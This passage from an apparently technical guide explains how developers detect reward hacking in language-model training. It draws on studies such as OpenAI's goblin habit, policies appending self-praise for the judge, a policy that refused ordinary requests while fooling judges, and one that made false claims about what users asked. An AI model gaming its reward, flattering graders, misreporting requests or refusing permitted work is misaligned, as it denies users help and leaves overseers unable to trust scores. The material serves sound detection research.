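*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses edits to repair a reward model. It generates explanations of the model's preferences, selects those that seem unrelated to quality, and adds each suspect feature to the worse answer in a pair while trying to preserve that answer's content and quality. Further training then teaches the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. A developer could use the same pairs as a test by counting how often the added feature reverses the model's preference. But with only one rewrite, unrequested corrections might improve the worse answer,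 and the training would then teach the reward model to ignore a real improvement.

Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature and removing it can have quite different effects on the score. Before training, the effect of adding a feature is more useful because it shows how much a policy could gain from it. After training, the developer needs to know how much the policy's outputs would lose without it.

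Double rewriting can also miss a trained policy's exploit, because it never scores the policy's own words. If the exploit is a particular cadence that the rewriting model always removes, neither rewrite will contain it and the measured effect will be close to zero. Where possible, it is better to make the edit with a simple program, such as one that deletes a stock opening sentence or removes bold type, because this changes nothing else.

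### When the form is part of the quality

The main objection to edit tests in creative work is that form and content can't be cleanly separated. Suppose a story ends with the sentence "She had kept every letter." followed by a new paragraph with the single word "Unopened." Merging them into "She had kept every letter unopened" keeps the meaning but loses the surprise. If the score falls, the reward model may be responding to a loss that a good reader would also notice.

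Automatic checks of meaning won't catch edits that make a text worse without changing its meaning. Akter and colleagues also tried switching between formal and casual language, reordering sentences that didn't depend on each other, and adding or removing words such as "however". All of these edits passed the usual checks, and the detector's F1 score fell only slightly, to 0.709. Such edits may be acceptable in a factual answer, but a wedding speech is usually worse in formal language, and a joke can fail if its sentences are reordered.

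A drop in score after an edit is therefore evidence of exploitation only to the extent that it exceeds readers' own preference for the original. Suppose that merging the short paragraphs lowers a Bradley-Terry reward model's score by 1.5 points. The model then predicts that readers will choose the original 82% of the time. If they do, the drop matches their preference. If they choose it only 55% of the time, their preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 points, and the reward model overrates the short paragraphs by about 1.3.

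Asking readers to compare the original with the edited version also takes fewer comparisons than asking whether the trained policy still beats the base model after editing. Suppose the policy beats the base model in 62% of comparisons before the edit and 52% after it. Detecting that drop takes about 385 independent comparisons with each version. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same difference means readers would choose the original over the edited version about 60% of the time, which takes about 195 comparisons to detect.

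With 200 comparisons, an even split is compatible with a true preference for the original of up to 57%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.28 points. This is far less than the 1.5-point fall in the score, so the developer could conclude that the reward model overrates the paragraphs. If the score had fallen by only 0.3 points, 200 comparisons would be too few to support that conclusion.

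Repetition needs a separate test, because a one-word final paragraph can work well in one story but become tiresome when every story ends that way. The developer can give one group of readers ten of the policy's stories as written and another group ten edited ones, then compare how much each group wants to read an eleventh.

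## Tracing a higher score to particular habits

If the developer has no particular habit in mind to edit out, they can compare the policy's outputs from early and late in training and list the features that became more common. They can then check whether the reward model scores answers with each feature higher than other answers to the same prompt.

### Listing what became more common

The base model and the latest checkpoint answer the same prompts, and a program counts words, phrases, punctuation and formatting in both sets. Longer answers contain more of everything, so the comparison has to adjust for length. If a word appears at random once in 10,000 words, lengthening the answers from 500 to 1,000 words raises the share of answers that contain it from about 5% to 10%, even though its rate per word has not changed.

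Chance also produces false leads. A search through 10,000 words at the 5% significance level will flag about 500 even if training changed nothing. The developer can search on half of the prompts and keep only the words that also became more common on the other half.

Word counts miss habits with no fixed vocabulary, such as ending every story with a reconciliation. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a policy to act as an auditor, a language model that questions another model to uncover hidden behaviour. Under two early reward designs, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. To find such habits, Rosu and Wang had a small model write a one-paragraph summary of the auditor's strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts. They then grouped similar summaries, named each group by how it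 differed from the others, and tracked how common each strategy was during training.

The same method could work for fiction if the summaries described plots and endings. However, it can only find habits that appear in the summaries, and a plot summary will probably omit habits of style, such as making every third sentence a fragment.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

An increase in a feature doesn't prove that the reward model favours it. To check, the developer generates many answers to each prompt, subtracts the average score of the answers without the feature from the average score of those with it, and averages the differences over all prompts. Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because some prompts are more likely to produce the feature. For example, fairy tales contain more goblins than cover letters do, and a reward model might score fairy tales higher for reasons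 unrelated to goblins.

The best checkpoint for this comparison is one where the policy uses the feature some of the time. Suppose each prompt gets 16 answers. If 1% of answers have the feature, only about 15% of prompts will have an answer with it to compare with the rest. At 30%, almost every prompt will have both kinds. At 99%, the comparison is as difficult as at 1%, because hardly any answers lack the feature. Some training methods, such as GRPO, already generate and score a group of answers to each prompt, so a developer who saves the answers and scores can make the comparison without generating or scoring any more.

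### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the most detailed public case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add both to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

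The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the team looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and not take itself too seriously. That personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

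OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21. With that many, a reward with no preference would produce a result at least this lopsided about 3% of the time.

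This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not the third of mentions that came from elsewhere. The team therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the instructions were present, so the habit had apparently spread to prompts where nothing rewarded it directly.

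Reused outputs can strengthen such a habit. When developers fine-tune a later model on text that an earlier one wrote, the new model learns the tic by imitation. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered that personality, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling the model not to mention them.

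The evidence that the Nerdy reward spread the goblin habit is fairly strong, since the habit was concentrated where the reward applied, and the reward scored answers with goblins higher than answers without them on the same tasks. It is less clear that the reward model responded to the word itself. The reward was meant to favour playful answers, which are more likely to mention goblins, so a model that scored only playfulness would also have scored those answers higher on average. Comparing the scores of otherwise identical answers with and without goblins would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. Its remedy doesn't separate them either, because it removed the whole reward and also filtered the training data.

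It is also unclear how much of this was exploitation. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming and that people differ on whether the habit is delightful or annoying, but it published no reader ratings. People who chose the Nerdy personality may have liked the creatures enough to justify the higher reward scores, in which case the habit improved their answers. The same habit may have made answers worse for someone who only wanted help with a tax form.

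### Bonus jokes and appended explanations

A small experiment with jokes also turned up a habit that may have raised the score. In *Generating the Funniest Joke With RL (According to GPT-4.1)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them. At first the judge rated only how funny each joke was, from 1 to 5, and the policy kept repeating classic jokes. A more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality made its jokes more absurd. The score rose steadily, and the policy began adding "bonus jokes" to the end of its jokes. One joke with an extra line about a tiny alien spaceship received 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, which the post's author thought far too generous.

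The author believed that GPT-4.1 gave higher scores for the bonus jokes but didn't report scores for the same jokes without them. The policy might have learned to add them because they raised the score, or they might have been a side effect of the absurd style that the originality criterion rewarded. Deleting everything after the first punchline and scoring the jokes again would be an easy way to find out.

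The second version of the experiment rewarded only humour, though the judge still had to consider originality. One of the two top-scoring jokes was about a timeshare in hell. Worried by how highly GPT-4.1 rated jokes about people being scammed by the devil, the author restarted training from an earlier checkpoint. The new run ended with a rambling joke about a cat, a laser pointer and unionised mice. Runs with the same reward can evidently settle on different habits, so a habit's absence from one run doesn't mean that the reward model wouldn't score it highly.

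A commenter reversed the reward and trained Qwen to write the least funny joke possible. The best attempt ended with a note explaining that it was a non-joke and nobody would laugh. The note is addressed to the judge more than to an audience, much like the self-praise that Jia and colleagues found in creative writing.

Their paper measures that self-praise in two policies trained from the same base model. One was trained with a conventional reward model, and the other, Writing-Zero, with a judge that writes a critique of two texts before scoring them. For comparison, the team also measured a writing model trained on examples. The paper doesn't state the units of length, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

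| Model | Mean length | Appended explanation | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 1,455 |
| Pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 | 1,234 |
| Learned from examples | 1,251 | 125 | 1,126 |

The appended explanations account for about 62% of the difference in length between the first two models. Without them, the first policy's texts would still be 18% longer, and that extra length could be padding or useful detail. A developer can cut the explanations with little risk to the story, but would need readers to judge the rest.

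The comparison doesn't prove that the conventional reward model caused the explanations, because the two policies also used different training algorithms. Comparing the reward model's scores for texts with and without an explanation would give more direct evidence, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. The paper does show that a policy trained with a more accurate reward model can have a worse habit. On the team's test pairs for cultural and creative writing, the conventional reward model agreed with people's preferences 64.7% of the time, and the pairwise judge only 57.5%.

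WritingBench, a public test of writing, would not have revealed the problem. The policy with the long explanations scored 8.87 on it and Writing-Zero scored 8.29, even though Jia and colleagues had seen some of the first policy's responses turn into unreadable gibberish during training. On the team's own test, scored by a reward model that tracked human judgements closely, that policy scored 2.83 and Writing-Zero scored 3.84.

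### When better answers share the habit

Answers that show a habit can score higher because they are better in some other way. Suppose a policy writes 100 stories, half of them long and half short. The reward model ignores length and gives 8 points to any story with a strong plot and 5 to any story with a weak one. Strong plots tend to take more room, so they are more common among the long stories.

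| | Strong plot (8 points) | Weak plot (5 points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 long stories | 40 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 50 short stories | 15 | 35 | 5.9 |

Long stories score 1.5 points higher on average, but making a story longer without improving its plot would not raise its score. Plot confounds the comparison because it affects the score and is also associated with length. Comparing answers to the same prompt does not remove this confounding, because those answers also differ in plot.

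Training on this score would still make the stories longer. If the policy stopped writing weak plots and otherwise kept the same mix, the share of long stories would rise from 50% to 73% (40 out of 55). A developer who saw length and score rise together might suspect exploitation, even though the score rose because the plots improved.

Comparing long and short stories of equal quality fully removes the false effect of length only if readers judge every plot correctly, since all strong plots score 8 and all weak ones 5. If readers misjudge one story in five, most of the false effect remains. Long stories still average 0.9 points more than short ones among the stories readers call strong, and 1.2 points more among those they call weak.

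The developer can avoid this problem by checking whether the reward model favors long stories more than readers do. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores in the table predict that readers will choose the long story in about 73% of randomly matched pairs of one long and one short story. If readers choose it that often, the reward model isn't overrating long stories as a group, whatever the reason for their higher scores. If readers choose it only half the time, the model is overrating them. This comparison doesn't identify which feature the model overrates, so the developer still needs an edit test to repair the model.

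### How quickly a habit spreads

The difference in score also helps predict how common a habit will become. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is mainly interested in misaligned traits and wants developers to be able to remove the pressure that causes them. The team reports verifying the framework empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines.

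Evolutionary biologists have long studied a similar question about traits in a population. Their general accounting rule is the Price equation, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) uses to split the change in a trait's average into two parts. With both sides multiplied by average fitness, the equation is

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

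Here $z_i$ is the value of the trait in individual $i$, $w_i$ is that individual's fitness, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right is selection, which makes a trait more common if it occurs together with high fitness. The second is transmission, the change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

To apply the selection term to a policy, treat its possible answers to one prompt as the population. Let $z_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ has the habit and 0 if not, and let fitness be the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. If that factor increases in proportion to the answer's score, the change in the habit's frequency $p$ is

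$$\Delta p = \eta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and the brackets contain the difference in average score between answers with and without the habit. Some simple reinforcement learning methods follow dynamics of this form, though training a large language model is messier.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and answers score 0.5 points higher when they contain the habit. In the next step, a habit found in 1% of answers grows by only 0.05 percentage points, while one found in 50% grows by 1.25. If the score difference stays the same, the habit takes about 48 steps to go from 1% to 10% and another 44 to reach 50%. A rewarded habit can therefore stay rare for some time before it becomes obvious, so it makes sense to track its relative growth even when few answers contain it.

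However, the score difference rarely stays the same. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* points out that the Price equation is a mathematical identity, and that a trait's current covariance with fitness predicts only the immediate change. In the story example, long stories start with an advantage of 1.5 points. Once every plot is strong, the advantage is zero and the stories stop getting longer. If the reward model gave higher scores to length itself, the advantage would persist. Measuring the difference again at each checkpoint can therefore help distinguish a habit the reward model rewards from one that merely accompanied better plots. However, a difference can also persist because some other aspect of quality still varies.

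The selection formula also treats each prompt separately, but training a language model on one prompt changes its answers to others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more general equation for language models, in which each pair of answers, even to different prompts, has a coefficient for how rewarding one affects the probability of the other. This could explain how a reward that OpenAI applied only to the Nerdy personality also affected users who hadn't selected it.

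They could also explain why mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion in both settings. Suppose training triples the odds of a creature word everywhere. If 3% of Nerdy answers contained one before, about 8.5% will afterwards, and a rate of 0.04% in other answers will become 0.12%. Both rates roughly triple, but a developer who looked only at ordinary prompts would need thousands of answers to notice. Unfamiliar habits are easier to find where the relevant reward applies, and the developer can then check how far they have spread.

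## Warning signs in the model itself

Some warning signs of exploitation appear in the policy's probabilities, activations inside the policy or a reward model, and the spread of scores across several reward models. These signs don't require an outside judge at each checkpoint, but most of them can also appear when the policy is genuinely improving.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires only the policy and the rubric. During training, only the judge has access to the rubric. If the policy learns the rubric's criteria through training, its ordinary answers should become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

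At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

1. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's instructions, and the policy writes 10 answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. The policy computes the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of each answer, with the rubric still in view.
3. The developer removes the rubric, and the same policy computes the average log-probability of the same answer given only the prompt.
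4. The developer subtracts the second step's figure from the third's and averages over all 3,000 answers.

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to prompt $i$, $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, $N$ is 300 and $K$ is 10. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric's help. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means the rubric makes a typical token about 1.35 times as probable ($e^{0.3}$). If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, the factor falls to 1.11. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

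In the four runs with weak and strong training judges, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than this correlation, since any two curves that climb early and then level off will correlate strongly. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training score peaked at or just before the final checkpoint.

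The team repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies:

| Policy size | Step with the highest panel score | Step with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 400 | 325 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while choosing by the training score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap worked better, but both losses were small.

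Mahmoud and colleagues also tested two other explanations for a closing gap and found evidence against both. One was that the answers written with the rubric had got worse and drifted towards the ordinary ones, but in the weak-judge runs the panel's score for those answers stayed between 75% and 83% on medical prompts and between 65% and 69% on science prompts. The other was that longer answers full of predictable headings had closed the gap, but answers to medical prompts grew more under the weak judge (4.1 times) than under the strong one (2.8 times), and the gap stopped closing under the weak judge.

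### What a stalled gap means

A stalled gap shows that the policy is no longer getting closer to what it can write with the rubric's help, but it doesn't show when exploitation began. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel was already rejecting 39% of newly credited weight at the first measurement, long before the gap stalled. A policy can also stall because it has learned all it can, or because the learning rate is too low. If the training score keeps climbing after the gap stalls, exploitation is the likelier explanation.

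The gap can also miss new faults because it uses answers written with the rubric in view. Suppose half of a policy's ordinary answers turn into a useless template and the other half stay the same. The probability of any good answer falls by at most half, which lowers its log-probability by at most 0.69. That changes the gap by about 0.001 when averaged over a 500-token answer.

The gap also cannot measure what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap was still narrowing at the final checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the base model's answers.

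The method therefore needs a written standard that the policy can act on. This condition held in medicine, where the base model scored 75% when it could see the rubric, higher than any trained checkpoint scored without it. It may not hold in fiction, where a model told to end a story with a surprise may produce a stale twist. If the gap then closed, it would mean that the model had learned to write stale twists unprompted. Before relying on the gap, a developer should check that the chosen readers prefer the stories the model writes when it can see the rubric. If the reward model learned from preferences and has no rubric, someone has to write one, and the gap will measure only progress towards what that rubric describes.

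### Activations inside the policy

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that takes the policy's hidden states as input along with its answers, and updated it throughout training. They illustrate reward-model exploitation with a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed.

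To test whether hidden states reveal exploitation, the team sorted the policy's answers to 100 prompts by hand and chose eight exploiting and eight normal answers for each. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over each prompt-answer pair and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers, 0.75 among normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups.

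The two groups clearly differ, but the team already knew which answers belonged to each. Hidden states also encode a text's subject, and a simple word count could distinguish an apology from a proper answer. A useful detector would have to find exploiting answers among unlabeled ones and keep working as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues found that the hidden states for a single answer differed considerably between training steps, so examples from an early checkpoint may be a poor guide to a later one.

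Other detectors learn from labelled examples. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on ordinary data and the other entirely on examples of reward hacking. It tests the classifier on models fine-tuned on mixtures in which 5% to 90% of the data was reward hacking examples. This tests whether the classifier can recognise a diluted form of a known exploit, which is easier than finding a new one. *IR³* (2026) breaks a reward network's score into contributions from internal features and reports over 90% precision in flagging hacked outputs. To train or test such a detector on fiction, someone would first have to decide which stories were exploiting the reward model.

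### Outliers inside a reward model

A developer can also look for answers that a reward model represents unusually. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an information bottleneck to train a reward model that compresses each answer into a representation meant to keep only what helps predict human preferences. As policies over-optimised the reward, many of their answers became outliers in this representation.

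The extended version, by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turns this into a test. The developer records the representations $s$ of many answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The distance of a new answer is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

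The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an answer lies from the mean relative to how much answers usually vary in that direction. Suppose a representation has two independent dimensions with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer 2 units from the mean is at distance 1 if it differs along the first dimension, but 4 if it differs along the second. If the original answers are normally distributed, only 1% of them lie beyond about 3.03, so a test with that threshold flags the answer at distance 4. A checkpoint's warning score is the share of its answers that the test flags, and even an unchanged policy should score about 1%.

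The team applied this to four language models and 15 datasets. When policies trained on ordinary reward models, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policies' answers also declined late in training. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay much further from the mean than other answers. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably indicate hacking, so a developer needs a bottlenecked reward model for the test. The policy can train on a different reward model.

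GPT-4 chose its labels from a list of known patterns: excessive caution, missing the point of the request, and wordy or repetitive text. The validation therefore shows only that the measure tracks these faults, and new ones may look different. A bottleneck also keeps whatever predicts the recorded choices. If readers chose stories for their plots and those stories were also longer, length still predicts the choices and may survive the compression.

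Real improvement can also trigger the test, because a policy that learns to write much better dialogue than the original model may produce outliers. The developer can have readers compare a sample of flagged answers with unflagged answers to the same prompts. If readers like the flagged ones at least as much, the policy has probably found something new and good, or at least harmless.

### Disagreement among reward models

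Several reward models will often give similar scores to familiar answers and different scores to strange ones. A growing spread in their scores can therefore be a sign that the policy is producing answers that at least some of the models score unreliably. The developer has to put the scores on a common scale and subtract each model's average for the prompt. Otherwise, a model that gives high scores to all fairy tales would add to the spread without affecting which fairy tale scores highest.

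Comparing reward models works only for errors that the models don't share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that policies had more trouble exploiting a group of reward models than a single one, especially when the models in the group were pretrained differently, but could still exploit errors common to the whole group. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that reward models are often fine-tuned from the same base model and may develop correlated errors. Shared preference data can also cause correlated errors, because every reward model fitted to it can learn the same bias, such as a bias towards longer responses.

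Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error with a shared part $c$ and a separate part $u$, all independent of each other. Then

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u) \qquad\qquad \text{variance of the average error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

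where disagreement is the mean squared difference between each score and the group's average. Here are two invented groups of four reward models:

| | Var(*c*) | Var(*u*) | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate errors | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Mostly shared errors | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The second group disagrees a fifth as much, but its average score is far less reliable. Better statistics can't fix this, because if every reward model overrates stories that end with a dream by 2 points, the scores are exactly what they would be if those stories really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that scores alone can't reveal a shared error, so the developer needs outside evidence of quality.

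In their tests on real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The judges may be somewhat more independent than this, because the team measured errors against another model's scores, and any noise in those scores looks like an error that all the judges share.

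A policy can find errors that most of its graders share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models together graded a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Their combined score kept rising while accuracy fell, because most of them approved the same faulty templates.

In matters of taste, high disagreement between reward models is also an ambiguous sign of exploitation. Models fitted to different groups of readers should score ornate prose differently, and an original story may get conflicting scores because it resembles nothing in their training data.

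### Distance and loss of variety

Training software usually reports the policy's KL divergence from the base model, but a large value is weak evidence of exploitation, as Raychev and colleagues' fiction experiments also suggested. Llama 3 policies trained with Huang and colleagues' reward model moved further from the base model than those trained with an ordinary reward model, but had a higher length-adjusted win rate (34.5% versus 28.4%) on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat models. In 2024 simulations by Miao and colleagues, the reference score fell as KL divergence grew under an ordinary reward model but kept rising under their reward model, InfoRM.

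Loss of variety is a little more informative. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when the policy puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. On science prompts, Yang and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.295 over steps 300 to 600 for the policy trained on the full rubric. Entropy was 0.347 when they randomly left out individual criteria, and 0.356 when they left out groups of similar criteria. The full-rubric policy also had the lowest reference score.

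But the reference scores had peaked by about step 240, before this period began, so the averages don't show that falling entropy would have given an early warning. Entropy also falls when a policy stops making mistakes or settles on a suitable format, and it rises if the policy starts writing gibberish.

In fiction, token entropy can miss repetition that readers notice. If a policy opened every story with the same line, as one of Raychev and colleagues' policies nearly did, but varied the rest, its average entropy would hardly change. Counting shared openings, names and endings across prompts measures this repetition more directly.

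### Reasoning effort

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects shortcuts by measuring how much reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. The test cuts off the model's written reasoning at successive points, has the model answer immediately, and records the reward each time. A model that solves a hard problem without a shortcut should need most of its reasoning, while one that has found the answer hidden in the problem's ID number can earn the reward almost immediately. A large area under the curve of reward against reasoning length therefore suggests a shortcut. In experiments with planted loopholes, the test detected hacking over 65% better in mathematics and over 30% better in coding than the strongest monitor that read the model's reasoning.

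The test assumes that honest success takes effort, which is a poor assumption for matters of taste. A model may write a good joke with no visible planning, and a judge will usually give a fluent first draft much of the score. The area would then be large for both honest and exploiting policies. An exploit can also take effort, for example when a policy plans how to fit every rubric item into a story that doesn't need them.

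## When independent judges are fooled too

The training score and the reference score can rise together because the policy has learned to produce something that both judges overrate. In one experiment, a policy stopped doing what users asked and still scored highly with two judges that had never been used to compute its reward.

### A policy that won over its reference

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the reference judge. It scored answers to a wide mix of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its scores. Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges first wrote out their thinking, a skill they had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The team used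 these judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

In a familiar pattern, most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their reference scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but no size prevented it. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

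With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores kept rising, so a developer comparing the two curves would have concluded that training was succeeding. But when the team read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it was consistently refusing ordinary requests and adding text that endorsed the refusal. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, had already been instructed to mark down outputs written to win a high score. The team rewrote its instructions to target this pattern, and the judge still didn't detect it.

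The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. That put it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, and the test used a different set of prompts.

The team trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the test's other set, hard technical questions. In the paper's example, it did attempt the task, but it also praised its own answer and made false claims about what the user had asked for.

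The experiment shows that a reference can fail almost completely, but not how often this happens. The two Qwen policies did not reach the Llama policy's level, perhaps because they started from different models, and the paper doesn't describe their outputs in as much detail. Both judges that the Llama policy fooled are OpenAI models, so a judge from another company might not have been fooled.

### Why the reference failed

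The reference judge never scored the policy during training, but the training judge had learned from the reference judge. The table shows how closely some of the training judges agreed with the reference judge on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for numerical scores.

| Training judge | Agreement with the reference | Policies' reference scores |
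|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 0.88 | Peak, then fall |
| The same, with rubrics written by the reference | 0.90 | Peak, then fall |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, trained on scores only | 0.85 | Peak, then fall |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, also trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | Keep rising |

The two reasoning judges agreed with the reference almost equally well, but only training against the one that had imitated its reasoning produced policies that the reference scored highly at the end. That judge probably learned the reference's weaknesses along with its standards, so an exploit that worked on the judge also worked on the reference. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly. Still, a developer who trains a judge on the reference's reasoning should assume that the reference has become a weaker check.

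That can't fully explain why GPT-4.1 also approved of the refusals, since none of the training judges had learned from GPT-4.1. It may share training data or methods with gpt-oss-120b. Developers also commonly train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so many judges may tend to approve of refusals that sound justified. Models from different companies share other weaknesses too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that answers with no substance can win approval from leading judges across companies. Several GPT models also gave high ratings to the literary nonsense described earlier.

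### Do stronger or more varied judges help?

A stronger judge helps, at least in mathematics. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on school problems, using Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes that never saw the correct answers.

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
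| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

These judges supplied the reward, so training directly rewarded the policy for fooling them. A reference judge kept out of training is less exposed to this, but even the strongest judge here ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers.

Adding judges from other model families helps less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim:

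$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 30% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 16.6% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 14.5%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each judge accepts only 25% of false claims, it falls to 13.0%.

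The team measured this on factual claims with 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under the correction used for correlated ratings of one prompt, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar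 judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same individual accuracy.

Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they had no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so better judges will not necessarily be more independent.

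### Training can create shared errors

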